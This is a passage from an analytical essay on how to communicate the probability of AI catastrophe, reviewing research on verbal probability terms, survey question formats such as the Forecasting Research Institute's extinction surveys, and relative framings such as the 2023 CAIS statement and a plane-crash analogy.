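The experiments with official terms mostly concern chances above 5%, while ratings of AI models presumably refer to much smaller ones. Doctors describe small risks every day, and their experience suggests that words work even less well for these. Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks*, asked 49 trainee surgeons in Britain which phrases they used with patients. The surgeons listed 84 phrases, 56 of which were each listed by only one surgeon. When Harris and colleagues tested the ten most common phrases, members of the public took them to mean higher probabilities than surgeons did, and disagreed more among themselves.

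The researchers had hoped to build a standard set of phrases from ordinary usage. They asked members of the public to suggest phrases for ten probabilities that surgeons need to convey, but people typically could not find a different phrase for each. The researchers dropped the plan and advised against using words to describe risks that are low but differ greatly in size, as the risks of AI catastrophes may.

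Their result is a problem for anyone who wants to add more terms below 1% to a verbal scale. The European Union uses such a scale for the side effects of medicines, in which "uncommon" means 0.1% to 1%, "rare" means 0.01% to 0.1%, and "very rare" means less than 0.01%. But Harris and colleagues note that people typically overestimate the probabilities these terms stand for, and official guidance recommends using the terms only with the figures beside them. The EU scale also conflicts with the IPCC's. A side effect with a 12% chance is "very common" on the EU scale, while an event with the same chance is "unlikely" on the IPCC's. Each scale makes sense in its own field, but an AI company that borrowed either would confuse readers who knew the other.

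### How severity changes the meaning of a word

Readers also adjust a word's meaning according to how common the event is. A "slight chance" of rain suggests a higher probability in London than in Madrid, because people know it rains more in London. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* found that even professional weather forecasters took an event's base rate, or background frequency, into account when they interpreted statements about medicine.

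The severity of the event also matters, although it is hard to separate from the base rate because severe events are usually rarer. Someone who gives a lower figure for a "slight chance" of cancer than for a "slight chance" of warts may know that cancer is less common. To try to separate the two effects, Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when using such phrases about various conditions. The estimates were at first lower for more serious conditions. When Weber and Hilton told participants that all the conditions were equally common, estimates rose with severity but fell again for life-threatening conditions.

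Harris and Corner (2011) found that people interpreted the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome was worse, in experiments designed so that the base rate could not explain the result. People may prefer to err on the high side because underestimating a serious danger usually does more harm than overestimating it.

Patt and Schrag found the opposite in a 2003 experiment, reported in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*. They had half of a group of 152 science students at Boston University play television forecasters who had to describe a 10% chance in words. These students chose stronger words for a hurricane than for a snow flurry. The other half played viewers who heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". The viewers' most common estimate was 1% to 10% for the hurricane and 10% to 33% for the snow flurry.

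Patt and Schrag think that speakers exaggerate serious dangers, and that listeners expect this and discount what they hear. In ordinary conversation the two habits roughly cancel out. An official scale stops speakers from exaggerating, but listeners still discount, so they could underestimate the worst dangers. This is plausible, but the students may also have thought that hurricanes reach Boston less often than early snow does, in which case the base rate would explain at least part of the difference.

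These findings conflict, and "a low risk of extinction" is an especially hard case because human extinction is as severe as an outcome can be and has no base rate. Harris and Corner's result suggests that readers would inflate the probability, while Patt and Schrag's result and the fall in Weber and Hilton's estimates for life-threatening conditions suggest that they would discount it. None of these experiments involved human extinction, so a company has no good way to predict which way its readers will err and cannot choose a word to correct for it.

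The word "risk" makes "low" more ambiguous because it can include severity as well as probability, as it does in Anthropic's August rating. Most people would call a 10% chance of missing a train a low risk, but a 10% chance of extinction is not low by any measure that includes the harm. Anthropic's "low" should therefore imply a tiny probability of extinction, though a reader used to calling everyday risks low could think it means 10%.

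Context still has some influence on how people interpret numerical probabilities. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber gave people numerical forecasts from experts and asked how certain the events seemed. One forecast gave a 30% chance of catching mild malaria on a trip. People who thought the destination was Calcutta described the chance in stronger words than people who thought it was Honolulu, and later remembered a higher figure. But anyone who misremembers the figure can correct it by checking the forecast, while checking a forecast that said only "low" would not tell them what probability was meant.

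### What "unlikely" draws attention to

Two phrases can stand for the same probability but direct attention to different outcomes. "It is unlikely that the area will flood" makes people think about why it might stay dry, while "There is a small probability that the area will flood" makes them think about why it might flood. Psychologists call this property directionality. A phrase is negative if it draws attention to the event not happening, and positive if it draws attention to the event happening.

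Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, studied the effects of directionality in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In the first, 301 people in Britain interpreted four phrases as meaning average probabilities between 15% and 19%. They also chose a reason to complete a sentence about a possible flood. When the sentence used "unlikely", 91% chose a reason against a flood, such as the area being far from the river, compared with 86% for "the likelihood is low", 43% for "a small probability" and 21% for "a small possibility". "The likelihood is low" therefore works as a negative phrase even though it contains no "not" or "un-", and the same is probably true of "the risk is low".

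Negative phrases also made people think of extreme outcomes. In the second experiment, 481 people looked at a graph of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise. When asked to name an "unlikely" rise, 60% chose an amount that no model had predicted, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". Most participants had understood the graph, and they chose such amounts as often as those who hadn't. When asked for a number, people put "unlikely" at about 24%, so they could give the word a sensible probability and still associate it with outcomes that no model had predicted.

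In another part of the experiment, participants imagined a climate scientist speaking in a panel discussion. When the scientist called a 3°C rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the other panellists, compared with 22% when the scientist said there was "a small possibility" of the same rise. In the fifth experiment, the researchers replaced the single scientist with the IPCC, asked 802 people how many scientists out of 100 would agree with a projection, and included a numerical version.

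| Projection by the IPCC | Scientists out of 100 who would agree (average answer) | People who focused on it happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

The numerical range had much the same effect as the positive phrase. So a company that replaced "unlikely" with a number would make the probability clearer, but would also change what readers think about. Juanchich and colleagues had expected the wording to affect how concerned people were, but people were about equally concerned in all four cases. Whether directionality changes people's decisions is a separate question.

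The results on disagreement may reflect participants' beliefs about climate change as much as the wording. Many participants probably already believed that severe warming was coming. If they heard that 3°C was "unlikely", they may have assumed that most scientists would disagree because they disagreed themselves. The sixth experiment supports this reading, since the choice of phrase changed perceived agreement mainly when people already expected the projected warming, and had little or no effect when the projection exceeded what they expected. Few people expect extinction, so the choice of phrase could have only a weak effect on perceived agreement about AI risk.

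Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases partly because negative ones hide the agreement among climate scientists. That reason doesn't carry over to AI, because experts disagree about the chance of a catastrophe and a phrase that suggested broad agreement would mislead people. The better reason to avoid "unlikely" is that it seems to describe something that can be ignored, and a 5% chance that everyone dies shouldn't be. Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible" may partly avoid this problem, since "not negligible" draws attention back to the danger.

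### The objection that nobody knows the numbers

Defenders of words can accept all of this and still make their first argument, that giving a number implies knowledge nobody has. There is evidence for part of this objection. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* cites research in which people took precision as a sign of expertise, unless it seemed unjustified. This supports Gold's complaint that the public would mistake Hubinger's 10% for an expert estimate.

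But an honest number can be a range. Budescu and colleagues argue that a statement should be as precise as the evidence, and a range can achieve this better than a word can. In their 2009 experiment, some volunteers saw the IPCC's full ranges and others saw narrower ones. For "unlikely", the span between the lowest and highest values that people thought possible was 25 percentage points with the full range and 16 with the narrower one. Readers can therefore tell from a range how much the author knows. An author cannot adjust a word in this way, and its vagueness comes from the language as well as from the evidence. Some readers thought that "very likely" in an IPCC report meant 65%, which was surely not the intended meaning.

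Readers can interpret ranges differently too. In "unlikely (10–40%)", the range could be the standard definition of "unlikely" or the experts' uncertainty about this particular event. An author can avoid this confusion by leaving out the word. Dieckmann and colleagues (2017) also found that people interpret a range in line with their existing views, so a sceptic and a worried reader may draw different conclusions from the same range. In an earlier study, they found that adding a best estimate to the range reduces these differences.

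A best estimate is particularly useful for very small chances. Suppose that a company puts the chance of a catastrophe between 0.01% and 10%. A reader who looks for the middle of the range would probably add the two ends and divide by two:

(0.01% + 10%) / 2 ≈ 5%.

An expert who thinks in factors of ten would instead look for the point that is as many times larger than the bottom as it is smaller than the top:

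√(0.0001 × 0.1) ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3%.

The two answers differ by a factor of about sixteen, although both people read the range correctly. If the company adds that its best estimate is 0.3%, readers don't have to guess where in the range the risk lies.

Companies may also fear that admitting so much uncertainty would make them look incompetent. Juanchich and colleagues cite several studies in which listeners did take admitted uncertainty as a sign of incompetence, but others in which it increased trust in scientists. In one of these, openness about the drawbacks of COVID-19 vaccines made people less willing to accept a vaccine but increased their trust. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that statements of uncertainty about facts and figures reduced trust only slightly, and mainly when they were in words. A company would therefore probably lose less trust by giving a numerical range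 than by admitting uncertainty in words, though its openness might still make some people less willing to accept its product.

Experts can get used to giving numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added figures to its verbal qualifiers from 2004 to 2011, such as "very unlikely (1/10)" for the chance of a war. The analysts resisted at first because they thought readers would take the figures for scientific measurements. Barnes, who introduced the practice, reports that they came to accept it and that it made people pay more attention to the judgments behind the words. This is one unit's experience, told by the practice's main advocate. It shows that analysts can make the change, but not that the numbers improved their forecasts.

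Numbers also seem to protect a forecaster's reputation when something improbable happens. An event with a 20% chance should occur one time in five, but when it does, people tend to think that a forecaster who called it "unlikely" was wrong. *When unlikely outcomes occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark) compared forecasts that used words, numbers or both. Forecasters lost the least credibility when they had used only numbers, whether a single figure or a range. This protection is irrelevant to forecasts of extinction, since nobody would survive to judge them, but AI companies also make predictions about lesser incidents, some of which will happen even if the predictions are sound.

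## How the format of a question or a number changes the estimate

Someone who gives a number may not have had one in mind before hearing the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked members of the public about human extinction in two ways, the typical answers differed by a factor of more than half a million.

### The tournament's two public surveys

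The surveys accompanied the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 80 experts estimated the chances of catastrophes from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%.

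For comparison, the institute put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, according to a summary Bridget Williams wrote for it. Answering in percentages, they gave a median probability of 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, so the public seemed to hold much the same views as people who had spent months on the subject.

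The institute then gave people from the same sample a new version of the question. They first saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after examples | Size of the drop |
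|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

According to the first version's figures, AI is six thousand times more likely to kill everyone by 2100 than lightning is to kill a given person over a lifetime, but according to the second's, it is a hundred times less likely. Respondents' views of how AI compared with other dangers changed less between versions. The median estimate for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in the first version and half of it in the second.

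In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explains why it added the examples of familiar rare events. He suspected that people who give a small percentage often do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and that the examples might help them.

But the institute changed two things at once, the format of the answer and the examples, and had no groups that would separate them.

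| Format of the answer | Median for AI without examples | Median for AI with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | No data |
| 1 in X | No data | 1 in 30 million |

The format could explain much of the gap between the percentage and odds estimates. As a percentage, 1 in 30 million is 0.0000033%, which few people would think of typing. Someone who considers extinction almost impossible may just enter 1 or 2. One reader commenting on the institute's announcement expected the gap to persist even with very few examples, because people mostly see odds used for long shots such as lotteries, and percentages for events such as elections.

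The examples could also have lowered the estimates. Another reader thought a list of very improbable events would lower them more than a change of format would. A third possibility is that people who had already given one answer took the new version as a hint that their first answer had been too high. Randomly assigning new participants to the four combinations in the table would distinguish between these explanations.

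### Follow-up experiments

The institute ran a follow-up with a different list of examples that left out the least probable ones. Karger reports that several respondents then chose the lowest number on the list, which is good evidence that the examples affect people's answers. These respondents were in effect saying that extinction by AI was as unlikely as anything on the list, so their estimates depended on which examples the researchers had chosen. Karger could not say whether such people misjudge small probabilities or just want to convey that the risk is very low.

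People may also express optimism about AI while giving a high probability of catastrophe. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI but put the chance of extinction at about 15%. A reader who saw only that number would take her for a pessimist.

Examples can make an estimate more accurate when the true figure is known. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as the answer. This is only one guess, but it shows that examples do not always lower estimates. Examples are harder to justify for AI. Lightning is a sensible guide to bee stings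 because both are natural hazards that kill a few people every year, but nobody knows whether it is a sensible guide to extinction.

In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the new version on experts or superforecasters. It was running a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on rare events whose frequency is known. The first few hundred responses suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether this would hold up.

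The effect may be smaller among experts, because many had formed a view before the tournament and they are more used to small numbers. But the effect on the public was so large that a much weaker one would still matter. If examples reduced the experts' estimate a thousandfold, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

A year earlier, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), the institute had pointed out the wider problem that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. The question itself may therefore inflate the answer. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters can give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and to ask them whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one instead of asking for a number.

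According to Morris, some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller estimate of a catastrophe as if it were the larger. This makes sense if errors in both directions are equally likely. A reader, Stan Pinsent, objected that they are not, because people who believe 0.000001% will often say 0.001%, while the opposite mistake is rare. If so, the estimates already err on the side of caution.

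### Question wording in the survey of AI researchers

Specialists' answers also depend on the question, though the measured effects are far smaller. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In late 2023 they randomly assigned each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so differences between the groups should come from the wording or from chance.

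| What the question asked about | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question produced the highest answers, although it covers fewer cases than the first. AI advances could lead to extinction without humans losing control of AI, for example if people used it to build a lethal weapon. The second probability should therefore be no higher than the first, but its median was twice as high. The medians were also 5% and 10% when the researchers asked the same questions in 2022.

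The gap between the medians exaggerates the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the median from one round number to the next. The means differ by only about three percentage points, but that is about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A more likely one is that the second question describes how the disaster would happen, which makes it easier to believe in. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

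For a fourth question, nearly all participants had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction". The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, as in two of the other questions, but the mean was only 9%. The lower mean is odd because this question assumes that very advanced AI will exist, and its worst category is at least as broad as extinction. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have restrained people who would otherwise have given very high numbers. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to all these questions as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but less so for the means.

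The format had a larger effect on questions about dates. Half of the participants estimated the chance that AI would reach a milestone by a given year, and the other half named the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. Someone who thinks there is an even chance by 2050 should give that answer in either format. Yet for machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% point was 34 years away when participants estimated chances and 17 years away when they named years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an earlier survey in the series, found that the format affected the answers to all its prediction questions. The researchers do not know which format is more accurate, so they average the two.

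Averaging is reasonable when the answers differ by a factor of two, but it would not rescue the institute's public surveys. The ordinary average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is 1%, because the smaller number adds almost nothing. The midpoint in factors of ten is

√(0.02 × 1/30,000,000) ≈ 0.000026,

or about 1 in 39,000. The choice between these averages changes the result by a factor of nearly 400, and nothing in the surveys favours either.

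Grace and colleagues cite the institute's result as a reason for caution about their own. But they doubt that examples of rare events would radically lower researchers' estimates, partly because participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. That evidence is weak, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, and a high estimate is not necessarily stable.

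### Whether to ask for a probability at all

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, make a more basic criticism. They say the 2023 survey treated AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking them for the probability of extinction reveals little about how varied or uncertain their views are. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent disaster).

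The researchers' own survey drew 4,260 usable responses in the summer of 2024. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse with 10% and misinformation with 9%. The researchers present this result as a corrective to the attention extinction receives.

The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The open question measures what comes to mind first and allowed only one answer, so it cannot show how many people consider extinction a serious possibility. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about aligning and controlling AI separately, and some of the 4% who gave those answers may have had a catastrophe in mind. When Grace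 and colleagues asked how much concern various dangers deserved, the spread of false information also ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The criticism is stronger as an objection to forcing people to give a number. A participant who believes nobody can estimate the chance of extinction has no good way to say so in a box that accepts only percentages. They might enter 5% or 0%, or skip the question, and readers could not tell that 5% from one with reasons behind it.

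### Percentages, frequencies and "1 in X"

The format also affects how people judge a probability that someone else has worked out. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* that a risk generally seems smaller as a percentage, such as 5%, than as a frequency, such as 1 in 20.

In a 2000 experiment, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, 21% refused to discharge him, compared with 41% of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit such an act. Slovic and colleagues thought that the frequency made people picture the violent patients, whereas the percentage stayed abstract.

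*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), however, describes experiments by Joslyn and colleagues on weather forecasts, in which the choice between frequencies and probabilities made little difference. It mattered much more whether the forecast matched the decision. For example, someone deciding whether to protect plants from frost decides better when given the chance of frost than when given the chance that the night stays above freezing. Weather is also familiar, and a forecast of wind or frost probably brings fewer frightening pictures to mind than a violent patient does.

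When a risk is given as a frequency, such as 10 out of 100, people pay too much attention to the first number and too little to the second. Psychologists call this denominator neglect. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of every 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of every 100, even though the second rate is nearly twice as high.

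In 2011, Stefania Pighin and colleagues found that people judged a medical risk to be greater, and worried about it more, when it was written as "1 in X" than when it was written as an equal ratio with a larger first number. Denominator neglect implies the opposite, that "5 in 1,000" should seem a bigger risk than "1 in 200". One explanation for this 1-in-X effect is that people imagine themselves as the "1". Miroslav Sirota and colleagues ran five replications in 2014, and three of them showed no statistically significant difference. When they combined their results with the original ones, the effect was still there but smaller than Pighin and colleagues had estimated. The evidence doesn't allow a confident prediction about whether "1 in 200" or "5 in 1,000" will worry a particular audience more.

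The case for avoiding the 1-in-X format is stronger when readers have to compare several risks. In this format a bigger number means a smaller risk, and Schneider and colleagues warn that some readers will think a 1-in-700 chance is greater than a 1-in-500 chance. They recommend using the same denominator throughout, for example by comparing 20 in 10,000 with 14 in 10,000. They also suggest giving a probability in more than one format, such as "5%, or 5 out of every 100 people".

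This advice is hard to follow for extinction. Doctors can say that 5 out of every 100 patients will have a side effect because there are many patients. There is only one humanity, so "5 out of every 100" would have to refer to imaginary worlds. Still, Schneider and colleagues note that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals. For a risk of extinction, "1 in 30 million" is easier to read than 0.0000033%, though no easier to picture.

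These experiments also help explain the direction of the institute's result. If 1 in 1,000 feels like a greater risk than 0.1%, a person with a given level of worry will choose a smaller probability when answering in the 1-in-X format. But the experiments tested how people read numbers, not how they produce them, and the effects were modest. They are far too small to explain a 600,000-fold drop, so the examples, or the ease of writing a very large X, probably account for most of it.

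### Yearly and lifetime risk

The same danger can seem negligible when its probability is given for a short period and serious when it is given for a long one. In 1978 Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this with car accidents. At the time, a car trip in the United States had about a 1-in-3.5-million chance of ending in death. Over a lifetime of some 40,000 trips, that adds up to about 1%. People who considered the lifetime figure favoured seat belts more than people who considered the single-trip figure. The experiment measured attitudes, which may not have affected whether people wore seat belts.

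The choice of time period also affects any risk that a survey uses for comparison. The institute gave the chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime. If a lifetime lasts 80 years, the yearly figure is about 1 in 24 million. Respondents who saw that much smaller figure instead might have given even lower estimates for extinction. The institute's choice was sensible because a lifetime is about as long as the period to 2100, but a survey that asked about extinction over many decades and gave yearly risks for comparison would mislead people.

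Estimates should be higher for longer periods, and the tournament's AI experts gave median estimates for AI-caused extinction of 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. In the survey of AI researchers, adding "within the next 100 years" to the question left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. Perhaps most participants thought that if AI was going to cause extinction, it would do so within a century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the deadline. The tournament's forecasters also saw several dates, which encourages people to give different answers, while each researcher in the survey saw only one version of the question.

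### What a median estimate can support

The researcher survey supports the claim that many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A survey can also track changes in opinion when the wording stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked two of the questions in both 2022 and 2023, and the median answers did not change, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between.

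Comparisons between groups are useful when the groups answered the same questions in the same format. The tournament's experts and superforecasters did, so the eightfold gap between their medians for AI probably reflects a real disagreement, even if both figures are too high or too low. Comparing the researchers' 5% with the superforecasters' 0.38% is much less informative, because the researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment and set no deadline.

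A median does not show that a group agrees. In the researcher survey, the middle half of the answers to the first question spanned 19 percentage points. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16% because a minority gave very high numbers. Someone calculating expected deaths would use the mean if they wanted to weight every researcher's opinion equally, while a headline writer would probably use the median, and both could accurately say that their figure came from the survey.

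A median is weakest as a measurement of the risk itself. Karger advises checking whether a decision would change if the chance of extinction were 0.3% instead of 3%, and being wary of the decision if it would. The check would have to cover a far wider range to include the public surveys' estimates of 2% and 1 in 30 million. Suppose a regulator allowed at most a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction per year. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the 2% estimate is about 1 in 3,900 a year, roughly 260 times the limit. The 1-in-30-million estimate is about 1 in 2.3 billion a year, less than 1/2,000 of the limit.

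## The case for comparisons with other dangers

Few people have an intuitive sense of a one-in-a-million chance, but most can say which of two dangers worries them more. This is the main argument for relative framing, which compares a risk with another risk or a baseline instead of stating its probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's public surveys give this argument some support. Respondents seemed to have no stable number in mind for the probability of extinction by AI, but their view of how AI compared with other dangers changed much less.

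People can also rank dangers badly. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, participants thought tornadoes killed more people in the United States than asthma, although asthma killed about twenty times as many. Tornado deaths make the news and are easier to remember. A comparison therefore works only if readers have a roughly correct idea of the familiar risk, which is doubtful for something like nuclear war.

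### Ranking by priority: the 2023 statement

The best-known comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", and gave no probability. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signatories.

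DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, in which the organisers wrote that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that they hoped a succinct statement would help. Leaving out a numerical estimate probably made the statement easier to sign, since people whose estimates differ tenfold can still agree that the problem deserves attention.

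But a priority is not a probability. Suppose that nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and would kill a tenth of humanity, while AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. The expected share of humanity killed is the same:

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 for nuclear war, and 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 for AI.

Someone could reasonably give AI risk and nuclear war equal priority while thinking nuclear war ten times more likely, because priority also depends on how much good extra effort would do. The press release's headline blurred this distinction by describing the risk itself as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a stronger claim than the one people had signed.

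Unlike a percentage, a comparison can also suggest what to do. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the release that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort.

### Why some people rejected the statement

In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities recruited another 1,101 US adults in 2023, asked them to explain their answers, and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes. A comment could count towards more than one theme.

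| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |

The researchers did not count objections to the comparison separately. The nearest figure is the 36% who preferred other priorities, about 123 people or 11% of the whole sample. Many of them rejected the comparison, including one who wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Others named problems that the statement never mentioned, above all climate change. Objections to the comparison also appear under other themes. For example, one respondent thought AI could become dangerous in the distant future but that giving it as much attention as nuclear war now was an exaggeration.

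Part of the trouble is that the word "alongside" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities points out that readers could take the statement to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that it should be among the risks governments work on. A respondent who thinks AI is dangerous, but less so than nuclear war, would reject the first claim but could accept the third.

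The researchers say such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but that their data don't show one. Someone can reject the comparison and still think the risk from AI is large. The comparison may also help by making clear that the statement is about mass death, not lost jobs. Everyone in the survey saw the comparison, so an experiment that left it out for half the participants would be a better test. People's stated reasons may be rationalisations, and the sample was not nationally representative.

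### The plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing

A comparison to a single familiar risk is more vivid than a ranking, and it usually includes a number. During the September 2026 dispute, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe.

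The analogy is right about the size of the number. People who are used to hearing about a 10% chance of rain, which hardly matters, may not notice how large 10% is when the outcome is death. But a flight lasts a few hours, whereas Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. Suppose that one flight in four million crashes and kills everyone on board. A person would have to take about 420,000 flights, or about 115 a day for ten years, to run a 10% chance of dying. This comparison is less dramatic than a single dangerous flight, but it covers the same period as the estimate, and the risk still looks very large.

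The analogy leaves out how uncertain the estimate is. A manufacturer's safety chief would have test results and accident records to go on, while Hubinger's figure was a personal judgment about something that has never happened. A passenger who heard that the chance of a crash was somewhere between 0.1% and 50% would still refuse to board, so the uncertainty matters less for that decision than for what to do next. Learning more could change an uncertain estimate a great deal.

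The plane comparison also leaves out the benefit of taking the risk. An airline passenger gains only a trip, which is not worth a 10% chance of death, and Axios adds that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a drug. Yet people with a deadly cancer sometimes accept treatments that are about as dangerous, because the alternative is worse. Most patients would probably choose an operation with a 10% chance of killing them if they had a 50% chance of dying without it. An advocate of fast AI development could therefore compare the same 10% risk to surgery instead of a flight and reach the opposite conclusion. But that comparison tacitly assumes that humanity is as badly off without advanced AI as the patient is without surgery.

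Both analogies also involve consent. A passenger can leave the plane and a patient can refuse the operation, but nobody can opt out of extinction. The passenger can also wait for a safer plane. Whether humanity can wait is one of the main points in dispute, since developers argue that if one of them stops, the others will carry on. People who use the plane analogy assume that humanity can wait without losing much, whereas those who use the operation assume that it can't.

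### Change from a baseline

Relative framing can also describe a change. If something raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from p to r, the absolute change is r − p and the relative change is (r − p)/p. "Doubles the risk" and "adds one in a million" describe the same change only if the risk started at one in a million.

| Yearly chance before | Yearly chance after | Relative change | Absolute change | Extra expected deaths, if all 8 billion people would die |
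|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | Doubles | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | Doubles | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| 10% | 20% | Doubles | 10 percentage points | 800 million |

A reader who hears only that the risk has doubled cannot tell which row applies.

Experiments in medicine suggest that relative changes make a stronger impression than absolute ones. In 1993 David Malenka and colleagues asked 470 patients to choose between two equally effective medicines, one with its benefit described in relative terms and the other in absolute terms. About 57% chose the first and 15% the second. In 2011 Elie Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies and found that relative reductions in risk seemed larger and were more persuasive than absolute ones, although people understood the two about equally well.

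In 1994, Eric Stone and colleagues found a similar effect for very small risks. People were willing to pay more for a safer product when told that it halved the risk than when shown the two tiny rates. The researchers thought people treated both rates as practically zero. If so, absolute figures can hide a real difference between small risks, just as relative figures can exaggerate it.

The exaggeration can do harm. In 1995 British regulators warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007) link the scare to an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The warning also left out that pregnancy, which many of these women would face, carries a higher risk of clots than the newer pill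 did.

A relative figure is useful even when nobody knows the baseline. Anthropic relied on one when it set its 50% benchmark for sabotage. If the expected harm from later catastrophes is H, sabotage that raises their likelihood by half adds 0.5 × H of expected harm, whatever H is. Anthropic could therefore treat sabotage as nearly as serious as those catastrophes without estimating the probability of either. This method helps rank dangers but can't show that any of them is small.

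### Marginal risk and its baselines

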